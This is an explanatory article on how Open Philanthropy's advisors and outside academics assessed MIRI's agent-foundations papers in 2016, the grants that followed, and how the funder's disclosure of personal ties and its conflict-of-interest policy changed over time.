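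## How did advisors judge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016?

Open Philanthropy published much more about how its advisors judged MIRI in 2016 than about Amodei's part in the 2015 competition, for which it gave only a few numbers. It published its method, its reasons and nine of the reviews, and MIRI published a forecast of the verdicts and a reply to them. After the review, Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. It explained its reasoning at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and it expected donors to want a frank opinion.

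### A digit of pi

Most of MIRI's research was in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent should work. The researchers doubted that people could make a smarter-than-human machine safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning, and they thought existing theories of reasoning had basic gaps.

One gap is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that a reasoner could settle by calculation but has not. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is 7. About 1 in 10 is a sensible answer, as it is for each of the other nine digits. Standard probability theory rules this out because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what the reasoner already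 accepts, and 0 to anything that contradicts it. The definition of pi determines the digit, so the theory allows only 0 or 1, although nobody knows which is right.

Two of the papers MIRI submitted each dealt with half of the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) gave a method that respects logical relations, such as the rule that a digit cannot be both 3 and 5. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) gave a method that learns from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of pi it would treat 3 and 5 as equally likely in later positions. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the simple ways of doing these two jobs did not fit together. He and his colleagues later found a method that does both, called logical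 induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements and requires that no trader with limited computing power could exploit the prices for unlimited profit at limited risk.

### The design of the review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. They were the two papers above, the unpublished logical induction result, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on software that reasons about itself.

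Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. Extra money would pay for new hires, so Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would do valuable research. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have co-written, because he was one of the reviewers.

This safeguard may have excluded the MIRI paper that Soares thought most likely to impress outsiders. The paper was about a problem in game theory, how players can learn to predict each other. Soares put the chance of a good outside verdict on it at 40 per cent or more, but Open Philanthropy did not review it. The paper built on earlier work that Christiano had co-written. Soares later explained only that it had not met other criteria, so the link to Christiano may have had nothing to do with the decision.

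Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy's program officer for scientific research, led the investigation and divided the questions between outside academics and the advisors. He asked the academics whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He told MIRI that he was not asking the academics whether the work would reduce the risks of AI. The advisors judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much additional results of the same kind would help with those risks.

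Each of the first four papers was read by two of the four advisors (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt). Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, though its count by paper adds up to only seven outside reviews. Logical induction had no outside review, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, including many conversations with its staff. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

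Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers anonymously, and three of the four advisors let it publish their reviews anonymously too. The table gives the main findings.

| Paper or result | Outside reviews | Outside estimates of difficulty | Advisors' published ratings of its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 1 | About 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
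| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | None given | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | A couple of weeks for an expert, or a day or two for a competent graduate student | Either "no special claim to relevance" or "less promising than usual" |
| Logical induction | 0 | None | Unpublished |

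### How much progress had MIRI made?

The academics and the advisors mostly agreed that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. *Asymptotic Convergence* had the worst reception. It concerns a forecaster who must predict the results of longer and longer computations, and so waits longer and longer to learn whether each prediction was right. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and could not confirm the result, but suspected that MIRI could repair the proof. The other thought the setting was too general to be useful, and also gave the estimate of a day or two.

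Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review but rejected the first reviewer's suggestion that a simpler standard algorithm would have worked, because the paper contained an example designed to make that algorithm fail.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the notable exception. An advisor illustrated its subject with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace its own code. Before installing a new version, the system should check a proof that the new version will also protect the file, and the new version must do the same for its successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult. They show that a consistent logical system strong enough for such proofs cannot prove its own consistency, so no version can simply prove that its own way of checking proofs is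 reliable.

Fallenstein and Kumar built a working tool that allows a chain of trust of any chosen length, though longer chains require stronger mathematical assumptions. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried the tool on a real self-updating program, and that a key component, a proof checker inside the logic, seemed to be missing.

Open Philanthropy asked its advisors how much work the papers represented in total. It summarised their view as being that the papers amounted to what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison covered only the reviewed work, but it was unflattering for an institute that had spent $1.65 million in 2015.

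This is the review's best-supported finding, because academics who did not advise Open Philanthropy reached much the same opinion as its advisors. The academics were also better able to judge the mathematics. Both advisors who reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit.

### Would the research make AI safer?

Only the advisors and staff judged relevance. The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks, though some thought it could be beneficial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The forecasting exercise earlier that year had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036, by any route, at 10 per cent or more. Their strongest judgment therefore applied to a scenario that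 they took seriously but did not treat as certain. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance particularly tentative.

In their published reviews, both advisors who assessed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper doubted that advanced AI would reason by proving theorems. They expected it to learn to reason well from experience, with its reliability checked by testing. As a result, the paper, which was the hardest of the set, was judged only slightly more relevant than the others.

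The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected that the paper offers guarantees only about what a system will eventually do, given unlimited time to compute. A system with this property could be certain today, without any proof, that a distant digit of pi is 7, as long as it would correct itself after enough further computation, so the guarantee does not protect anyone who has to act on today's answer. The advisor preferred research on the faults of existing methods. One example was research on Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning technique that tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and on a newer variant that corrects the error.

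Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He also defended MIRI's starting point. He argued that the best existing theories of ideal learning describe procedures no computer could carry out, so a method that a computer could run in principle, however slowly, was progress.

Some of the disagreement was a matter of research taste, a researcher's sense of which problems and methods are worth pursuing when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* wrote that, aesthetically, it did not strike him as a deep result that would shed light on much else, but he thought it very possible that he had misjudged it. An advisor who reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was also skeptical, but saw room for legitimate disagreement.

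The advisors also had a stake in rival approaches. When Open Philanthropy asked for better ways to attack the problem in *Asymptotic Convergence*, the advisor reviewing it listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, among others, but warned that the list was a very biased sample. The published reviews do not show whether Christiano or Steinhardt wrote this review. All four advisors had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes safety problems in machine learning terms. Open Philanthropy had said that it wanted to fund related work, as MIRI mentioned when it announced the grant.

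The advisors' opinions were not fully independent either. One cited Christiano's published view on whether MIRI's problem was real, and another talked to fellow reviewers and then added a passage that made the review more sympathetic to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's questions may also have biased the answers slightly. It asked how the work might matter for the safety of "future ML systems", meaning machine learning systems, while MIRI hoped basic research could lead developers to build a different kind of system.

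Rivalry does not fully explain the verdict. Christiano had his own approach to AI safety, yet he tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisors about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his longer experience might have given him a better understanding of the underlying problem. But his past work with MIRI could also have made him more generous, while having his own approach could have made him less so.

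### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. At $1.5 million, it would probably have committed to two years, and MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers. It rejected this option mainly because of doubts about agent foundations. It chose to give $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, with a strong chance of renewal.

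Open Philanthropy still gave a grant, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of MIRI's papers. It was unsure of its assessment, because MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did and clearly qualified judges were hard to find. If Open Philanthropy had underrated the research, the money could be very valuable, because other funders were unlikely to support such unusual work. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field. It saw some chance that MIRI would improve, since part of the staff had begun a second agenda closer to machine learning in May 2016.

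The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI also deserved some money for its early writing. As early as 2001, it had discussed in depth value alignment, the problem of giving a machine goals that match what people want. Part of the grant was payment for the considerable time that MIRI's senior staff had given to the review.

Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject. It therefore treated the size of the grant as a signal, and chose a sum similar to what it expected to offer strong academic researchers, though not the very best. Open Philanthropy still made a grant, but the advisors' doubts kept it well below the maximum.

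### MIRI's forecast and its reply

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them and to explain which results Open Philanthropy should find informative. This was good practice, because it put MIRI's expectations on record before MIRI knew the results. Soares estimated the chances that outside verdicts would be "good", "meh" or "bad": 20, 60 and 20 per cent for *Inductive Coherence*; 8, 57 and 35 for *Asymptotic Convergence*; and 10, 65 and 25 for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

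He predicted the general tone of the reviews correctly but was less accurate about the extremes. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper received the most enthusiastic outside review, though he had given "good" only a 10 per cent chance. He had also written that he would be surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer could not confirm the main result of *Asymptotic Convergence*.

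MIRI also predicted more generally that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, whether or not it represented substantial progress. If so, the reviews would carry little information, because good and bad research would get the same response. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior research fellow, gave a reason for this prediction in an email that Soares published with his own comments. Yudkowsky thought the most useful ideas in AI safety would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with a problem for years would look at the solution and think it obvious.

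The prediction deserved some weight, since an idea can look easy once somebody has had it. But if a research group treats unimpressed experts as uninformative, a funder has few ways to find out that the work is poor. The reviewers also distinguished between papers, since they praised Fallenstein and Kumar's and disagreed about Kosoy's. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem but saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as speaking at length with MIRI's staff.

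In its grant announcement, MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. It was still more confident than the reviewers because the two papers they had liked least had led directly to logical induction.

Soares attributed most of the remaining disagreement about priorities to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about making smarter-than-human systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he thought it was easier than they did to use basic research to influence what kind of advanced AI comes first. The reviews did not test either belief. He later described part of the outcome as an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, whoever reviewed them, but its staff thought he doubted only the outside reviews.

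### Dewey's 10 per cent

Open Philanthropy had promised to write more about its reasons, and in 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the part of agent foundations that included all the reviewed work. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that developers should worry if they could not explain why an advanced system would be safe.

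Dewey disagreed with MIRI about the remedy. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning derived from basic principles, but he knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that promising work would have won more support among AI researchers. The technical advisors' opinion was probably his most important evidence on this point. He had worked with them closely enough to be fairly confident that their views came from technical knowledge and research taste rather than dislike of MIRI's style.

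Dewey gave MIRI's programme about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers to build safe systems if it matured and people did little other safety research. He halved this to 10 per cent because he thought another approach, in which machines learn to reason from human examples and feedback, was likely to work. He wrote that his views on that approach drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Christiano's own research programme therefore helped to lower the funder's estimate of a competing one, even though he was the advisor who thought best of MIRI.

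Dewey also considered an argument against his own view. He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making that few professional philosophers had taken up, and its work on AI could have been neglected in the same way. He thought this less likely because he had evidence that the philosophical work was good but no similar evidence for the AI work. Soares replied that modern machine learning had also gained from basic theory, such as Bayesian probability, and that a good theory of logical uncertainty might be similarly useful.

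Dewey wanted the work to continue even at a 10 per cent chance, since few others would fund it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand its programme.

### The 2017 renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the previous rate. The grant came sooner than Open Philanthropy had planned, and mainly because of one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* does not name the reviewer, but describes them as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. "At least one of our close advisors" also rated the reviewer as outstanding.

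The four advisors had not changed their minds as a group. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One excellent and enthusiastic researcher is reasonable evidence for this more modest claim. The evidence would be weaker if Open Philanthropy had asked many people before finding an enthusiast, and it did not publish how many it had asked. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was comparably excited.

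The renewal also exposed a weakness in the timing of the 2016 review. No outsider could then examine the result MIRI considered its best. When an outstanding outside reviewer later did, the reviewer praised it, a very different response from that of 2016. The 2016 advisors still had some influence, because Open Philanthropy used their opinion to decide how much weight to give that praise.

Open Philanthropy's second stated reason for the increase was that it had made several more grants in the field since 2016, so a larger sum for MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere.

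The technical advisors' skepticism in 2016 limited one year's grant, but MIRI still became a major grantee of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy awarded it $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, which brought its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million. In 2019 Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, but it based the amount on the combined judgments of a committee on effective altruism grants.

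### Deep learning and MIRI's change of course

AI advanced through deep learning, the path the advisors had thought would make MIRI's work least useful, so their judgment on this point looks good. But Soares had written in 2016 that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based, so the success of deep learning does not refute MIRI's view of how AI would develop.

His hope that basic research could change the kind of AI that came first has fared badly so far. In 2017 MIRI began a separate line of research, which included a search for foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) includes Soares's statement that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was unsure whether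 the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory.

This project was separate from agent foundations, which continued alongside it. In 2020 a logic journal published a revised version of the Kosoy draft that the reviewers had disagreed about in 2016. MIRI also highlighted new work by Kosoy on reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the true one.

Soares's other belief, that people cannot make very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how those systems reason, is still in dispute. Developers of deep learning systems lack that understanding, and their safety methods remain imperfect. This somewhat supports MIRI's worry, but it is not evidence that agent foundations would have supplied the missing theory.

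Research is no longer MIRI's first priority. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would focus mainly on policy and public communication, including a push for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon attributed the change to lack of time and did not describe agent foundations as a mistake.

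MIRI's agent foundations team left in mid-2024. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its members would continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. Demski had co-written *Inductive Coherence*. By that August, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and was applying for grants to continue his research.

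## What did grant pages say about personal ties, and why did most of it disappear in 2017?

Open Philanthropy disclosed a professional tie, Christiano's past work with MIRI, on its page for the 2016 MIRI grant. Until August 2017, it also disclosed friendships, shared houses and other personal ties on some grant pages, in a section headed "Relationship disclosures". It then removed most of these sections. The list of ties for the 2015 Future of Life Institute grant is still available because GiveWell had published that page on its own website.

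### The 2015 list

Open Philanthropy's staff were still part of GiveWell in August 2015. GiveWell listed their ties to people involved in the competition, and the table sorts these ties by kind.

| Kind of tie | What GiveWell disclosed | Proposals affected |
|---|---|---|
| Friend and former coworker | Dewey, who helped to run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, then a GiveWell research analyst | None named |
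| Former employer | Beckstead had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, was still a research associate there and had social ties with many of its staff | 5 |
| Trustee | Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement | 2 |
| Former employer and shared house | MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a GiveWell analyst, and its current director, Soares, shared a house with two other analysts | 2 |
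| Friend and paid advisor | An unnamed applicant was a friend of several staff and a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy | 1 |
| Donor | An unnamed applicant was a long-time donor to GiveWell and a fan of its work | 1 |

The list covers at most eleven of the roughly 300 proposals, or under 4 per cent, and fewer if one applicant fits two rows. But GiveWell introduced these as ties to people who had "applied for and received grants", and if all eleven proposals won, they made up 30 per cent of the 37 grants. GiveWell did not say how many of the eleven won. In 2017 Open Philanthropy counted eight winning grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, so a substantial minority of the winners probably had some tie to its staff.

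Beckstead appears in three rows, which cover seven of the eleven proposals, so readers could see that one analyst had most of the ties. GiveWell stated that he took part in decisions about the grant, but not whether he stayed out of discussions of those seven proposals. Open Philanthropy's representatives concentrated on the proposals near the funding line, and readers could not tell whether any of the seven were among them. GiveWell also did not say what part, if any, Muehlhauser and Soares's two housemates had played in the grant.

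GiveWell did not say how much each tie mattered, except to call some cases it did not describe "more minor." The ties it did describe varied widely in strength. As a trustee, Beckstead shared legal responsibility for the Centre for Effective Altruism and had a duty to it while he was helping to decide on a grant that could benefit it. An applicant who admires GiveWell and has given it money gives the staff much less reason for loyalty.

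GiveWell's list also included none of Amodei's ties to applicants, although he had the most influence on the first round and one applicant also advised Open Philanthropy. GiveWell had promised to disclose the relationships of its staff, and Amodei was an outside advisor. The advisors clearly heard from some applicants, because Open Philanthropy says they learned that applicants were confused about the overhead rules and worried about who was on the review panel, and that Lempel passed this on to the institute.

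The record of the advisors' terms is limited, but the row on the paid advisor shows that Open Philanthropy was paying at least one scientific advisor by August 2015. GiveWell did not name the person, and the entry does not include the amount or purpose of the payments.

Open Philanthropy's copy of the page matches GiveWell's almost word for word until near the end. On GiveWell's site, the list of ties comes after the plans for follow-up. Open Philanthropy's copy goes straight from those plans to the list of sources, with no note that a section was removed. Everything else of substance stayed, including the staff's complaints about working with the institute and their view that its all-volunteer model was somewhat risky. The copy no longer discloses that one of the staff's main contacts for the grant was a friend of their colleague. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had separated in June 2017,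 two months before the removals, which probably explains why GiveWell's copy kept the list.

### Other AI grants

Few other lists of ties survive, and the best guide to how common such lists were is an outsider's table of about 200 Open Philanthropy grants, which the GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted on 12 August 2017. The table has a column headed "disclosed", which contains either a 1 or a 0 and which riceissa did not explain. It probably records whether a grant page had a relationship disclosure, because the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI grants both had one and are both marked 1.

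On this reading, Open Philanthropy disclosed ties on six of its 11 AI grants and on 20 of about 190 others. Those six grants made up 83 per cent of the AI money in the table, although OpenAI alone accounts for 69 per cent. In criminal justice reform, where Open Philanthropy had also hired for experience and connections, it disclosed ties on six of 64 grants. The staff may have had more friends in AI safety than in other fields. They may also have been more careful to disclose ties there because they expected outsiders to question these grants. Both explanations fit the numbers, but the first also fits what Karnofsky wrote about his social circle.

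The pages for three grants with a 1 now have no disclosure section. On the MIRI page, Open Philanthropy kept its explanation of why it had avoided papers Christiano might have co-written, which readers need to understand the review. The missing section may have covered ties like those in GiveWell's 2015 list, since Soares still ran MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Applied Rationality $1,035,000 in July 2016, although it thought the centre's management and operations fell below the standards it normally expected. It made the grant mainly because it thought the centre's values were close to its own and its workshops drew talented people into effective altruism and work on AI risk. Beckstead investigated the grant by talking to Anna Salamon, who ran the centre, and to other contacts in the effective altruism community. Readers have particular reason to ask about personal ties when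 a funder overrides its doubts because of shared values and the opinions of people it knows, but they can no longer find that information on the grant page.

In May 2016 the same centre had received $304,000 for SPARC, a two-week summer programme for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. Christiano was its programme manager and Steinhardt led its corporate fundraising, both as volunteers. Open Philanthropy based the grant largely on its good opinion of several instructors and hoped, among other things, to save Christiano, Steinhardt and others time on logistics. The first year's share was $137,000, more than the programme's 2015 budget of about $90,000.

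Steinhardt was already an advisor to Open Philanthropy, and by September it was calling Christiano one too. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* gives both men's university positions, but the surviving text doesn't mention their advisory role. The missing section may have explained it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute grant still notes that Steinhardt was an advisor, next to its praise for a workshop he had organised.

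Public disclosure had gaps even before August 2017. In March of that year, Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 to a prize for clear explanations of machine learning and agreed to administer it. Its grant page, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support*, names Olah among the other funders but does not mention that he advised Open Philanthropy. riceissa's table has a 0 for this grant, so the page had probably never included a disclosure. The conflict was slight because Olah was giving money to the prize, but he had an interest in its success, and Karnofsky had publicly described him as a close friend. A 0 in the table is therefore weak evidence that no tie existed.

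### The argument from a few great successes

Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's essay *Hits-Based Giving* in April 2016, while it was still publicly listing personal ties. One practice he rejected was to "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest". He considered a rule wrong for this kind of giving if it would systematically discourage the greatest successes imaginable, even if it was a good rule elsewhere.

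Karnofsky considered friends' advice because banning it might make him miss one of the few grants that mattered. This reasoning rests on expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. By this measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He thought shutting out people who closely shared his values could greatly lower the expected value of his organisation's work.

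This argument can be strong. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, and one does as much good as the other 99 combined. If a friend suggested that grant, a ban on friends' advice would have halved the good the funder did. If the ban also prevented a dozen worthless grants to friends, replacing them with average ones would have added back only about 6 per cent of the original total.

The numbers are a good reason to listen to friends, but a much weaker reason to let a person with a tie make the decision. If a colleague without the tie decides, the funder loses the great grant only if that colleague turns it down. Karnofsky expected the best ideas to look strange to most people, so an independent colleague might well reject them, and he wanted the single best-informed person to determine the grants in each area. But he also wrote that program officers are often friends of the people best placed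 to be their advisors and grantees, and that he aimed to scrutinise program officers less as he came to trust them. Under that approach, the person with the most ties would also face the fewest questions.

The argument barely supports keeping ties from the public. Staff publish a grant page after the decision, so the funder can only lose a great grant to disclosure if someone expects it and reacts in advance. An applicant might prefer to go without the money, or an investigator might avoid the grant out of embarrassment. Karnofsky's existing remedy for such embarrassment is to have other staff write the public page, which would work for disclosures too.

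Karnofsky also underestimated the harm of favouritism by treating a bad grant to a friend as another failure that a funder can tolerate. Such a grant takes money and staff time that could have gone to a stranger with a better idea. If great projects are as common among strangers as among friends, a funder that favours its friends will miss some.

Other parts of the essay suggest reasons to publish personal ties. Karnofsky admitted that it was sometimes difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. When that is true, a reader who doesn't know about the relationships doesn't know the whole case. He also wanted readers to understand the process behind each decision. He accepted that the write-ups would not always give people who did not already trust his organisation enough to take it at its word, and those people have the most use for a list of ties.

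The essay's five safeguards, such as telling decision-makers about ties and seeking out opposing views, all operate inside the organisation, so outsiders cannot check them. Open Philanthropy states in a footnote that it no longer writes publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations and has updated the essay to match. It did not show what it had changed, so readers of the current version cannot tell whether public disclosure was once among the safeguards.

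### From September 2016 to August 2017

Open Philanthropy began publishing less about its grants before it removed the disclosures. Until September 2016 it wrote in depth about most of them, and when it chose not to, it linked to a page of general reasons. The page explained that clear writing took scarce staff time, that a grantee might feel uncomfortable with what the staff wanted to share, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to be able to publish a short page without this seeming extremely unusual. That September it announced that it would still write in detail about some grants, but no longer by default.

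While Open Philanthropy normally disclosed ties, a reader who found no disclosure on a grant page had some reason to think that the staff had none worth mentioning, although the Distill grant shows that this could be wrong. Once that norm ended, readers could not infer anything from a missing disclosure, just as they can infer less from a short page when most pages are short.

Open Philanthropy continued to publish disclosures after the change of September 2016, and seems to have done so until a few weeks before the practice stopped. It included one on the OpenAI page in March 2017, and riceissa's table records one for a July 2017 grant of $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, an AI research institute. The time needed to write disclosures could not have been a strong reason to stop, since a list of ties takes up a paragraph or two and investigators already had to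 report the ties internally.

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures in August 2017 and removed "the bulk" of the old ones. It explained that its thinking about what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to infringe unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few because they had already been discussed publicly or were important to the basic case for a grant. It said it might still publish a disclosure if doing so would help other donors learn from its work.

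The privacy concern is serious. The 2015 list made public who lived with whom, and the people named in it may have had little choice. Who a junior analyst lived with could become a permanent public record because of a grant the analyst had no part in. Staff members' friends and partners had less reason to expect publicity, since they had not taken a job at a foundation.

This reason covers only part of what Open Philanthropy removed. Trusteeships, former jobs at a grantee and paid advisory work are professional facts that people often list on their own websites. The objection was also only to "some" disclosures, but Open Philanthropy removed most of them. Even for friendships, it could have disclosed the tie without the name, as GiveWell did in 2015 for the applicant who was both a friend of several staff and a paid advisor. A sentence such as "the investigator has a close friend on the grantee's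 staff" would have given readers most of what they needed.

Open Philanthropy explained its other reason less fully, without saying what had changed its mind about the value of sharing ties or whether anyone had complained. The exceptions make the remaining disclosures a poor sample, because disclosures already discussed in public were likely to survive. Readers cannot judge from Open Philanthropy's website alone how common ties were or how typical the surviving examples are.

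The new practice also applies to former advisors. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for research led by Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley. The investigator was Dewey, who had worked with the technical advisors since at least 2016. On the short grant page, Open Philanthropy described the research topics but did not mention that Steinhardt had advised it. Steinhardt had strong academic credentials, and the grant may have been an easy decision on its merits. But readers could consider whether his advisory role had influenced the decision only if they knew about that role from another source.

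### Objections and replies

People within the effective altruism movement later criticised this arrangement. Some pointed out that other large foundations published their conflict-of-interest rules and required staff with a conflict to recuse themselves, while Open Philanthropy only considered such conflicts internally. Others thought that an insular community, where grantmakers and grantees often met socially, needed stricter rules than an ordinary foundation.

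One reply was that it is unfair to discuss other people's relationships in public without their consent, particularly when nothing in the grant process required it. This is a good reason for outsiders not to speculate about private lives, but it doesn't settle what the funder should publish about itself, since a funder can ask staff for consent and describe a tie without naming anyone.

Another reply was based on professional ethics, where the person owed impartial advice can waive a conflict of interest. For example, a client may keep a conflicted lawyer because that lawyer knows the case best. On this view, Open Philanthropy owes impartial advice to its donors, so outsiders have no grounds for complaint if Tuna and Moskovitz know about a tie and still want the recommendation.

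This is the stronger reply, and it probably does cover the donors' own interests. Tuna approved grants herself, so internal disclosure informed someone whose own money was at stake. But a waiver works only for people who know about the conflict and are free to refuse the advice. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy turned down could not waive anything, and few other funders could have supported them. Open Philanthropy had also invited other donors to rely on its judgment, for example in its long account of the 2016 MIRI grant, and those readers could not take into account ties they did not know about.

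### Yearly lists and legal review

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had partly met the demand for published rules. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* describes an internal system with several steps. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and must update it at least once a year. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who gives them financial support.

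The legal team reviews the lists, consults the leadership and sometimes the investigator, and prepares a list of "material conflicts" with the steps the investigator must take. These range from internal disclosure to independent review to recusal. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict. Staff who fail to disclose a possible conflict may face a performance review, but nobody will hold it against them if they disclose too much.

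The summary also has rules on money. Staff should normally refuse gifts from grantees, must disclose any above $50 that they cannot politely decline, and need approval before accepting outside pay. They may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and the rules on personal investments also apply to bets on prediction markets.

Beckstead's friendship with Dewey, his past work at the Future of Humanity Institute and his trusteeship would have belonged on a list like this. The legal team, rather than Beckstead, would have decided whether he had to step aside from proposals by those organisations. Judging by the page GiveWell published, that is a clear improvement on the 2015 procedure, but the public would not have seen his list or the legal team's decision.

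The system could be weaker in a small field. Staff report their own ties, so it works only if they recognise when a friendship is close enough to matter. The remedy for a conflict also depends partly on whether other suitable reviewers are available, so the close ties that created conflicts in early AI safety would also have been a reason to choose a milder remedy.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the 2026 version of the summary, keeps most of this. The legal team now "recommends" measures, whereas in 2025 its list "requires" the investigator to take them. This may be only a drafting difference, because the 2026 text still calls the steps required. The 2026 version also omits some helpful examples from 2025, such as an investigator handling a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

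The 2026 summary also has a new section on nonprofit boards. A board member owes the organisation loyalty and often confidentiality, and both can conflict with a grantmaker's duties. Coefficient Giving therefore discourages board service, especially with grantees and possible grantees, though it allows it under certain conditions. It suggests attending meetings as an observer or giving detailed feedback instead. It would now discourage a trusteeship like Beckstead's or a seat like the one Karnofsky took on OpenAI's board in 2017.

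### Are outside advisors covered?

The policy applies to all "team members" and gives grant investigators the detailed duties. Neither summary mentions technical advisors, consultants or outside reviewers. The 2026 text defines grant investigators as "all individuals investigating or recommending grants", which, read literally, could include an outsider who recommends a grant, but the opening sentence limits the policy to team members. The full internal policy may be clearer.

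The omission could matter if, for example, an outside advisor recommended a grant to a former student whom the investigator had never met. The tie would not appear on the investigator's list, so the legal team would not review it. The approvers would learn of it only if the advisor mentioned it or the investigator asked.

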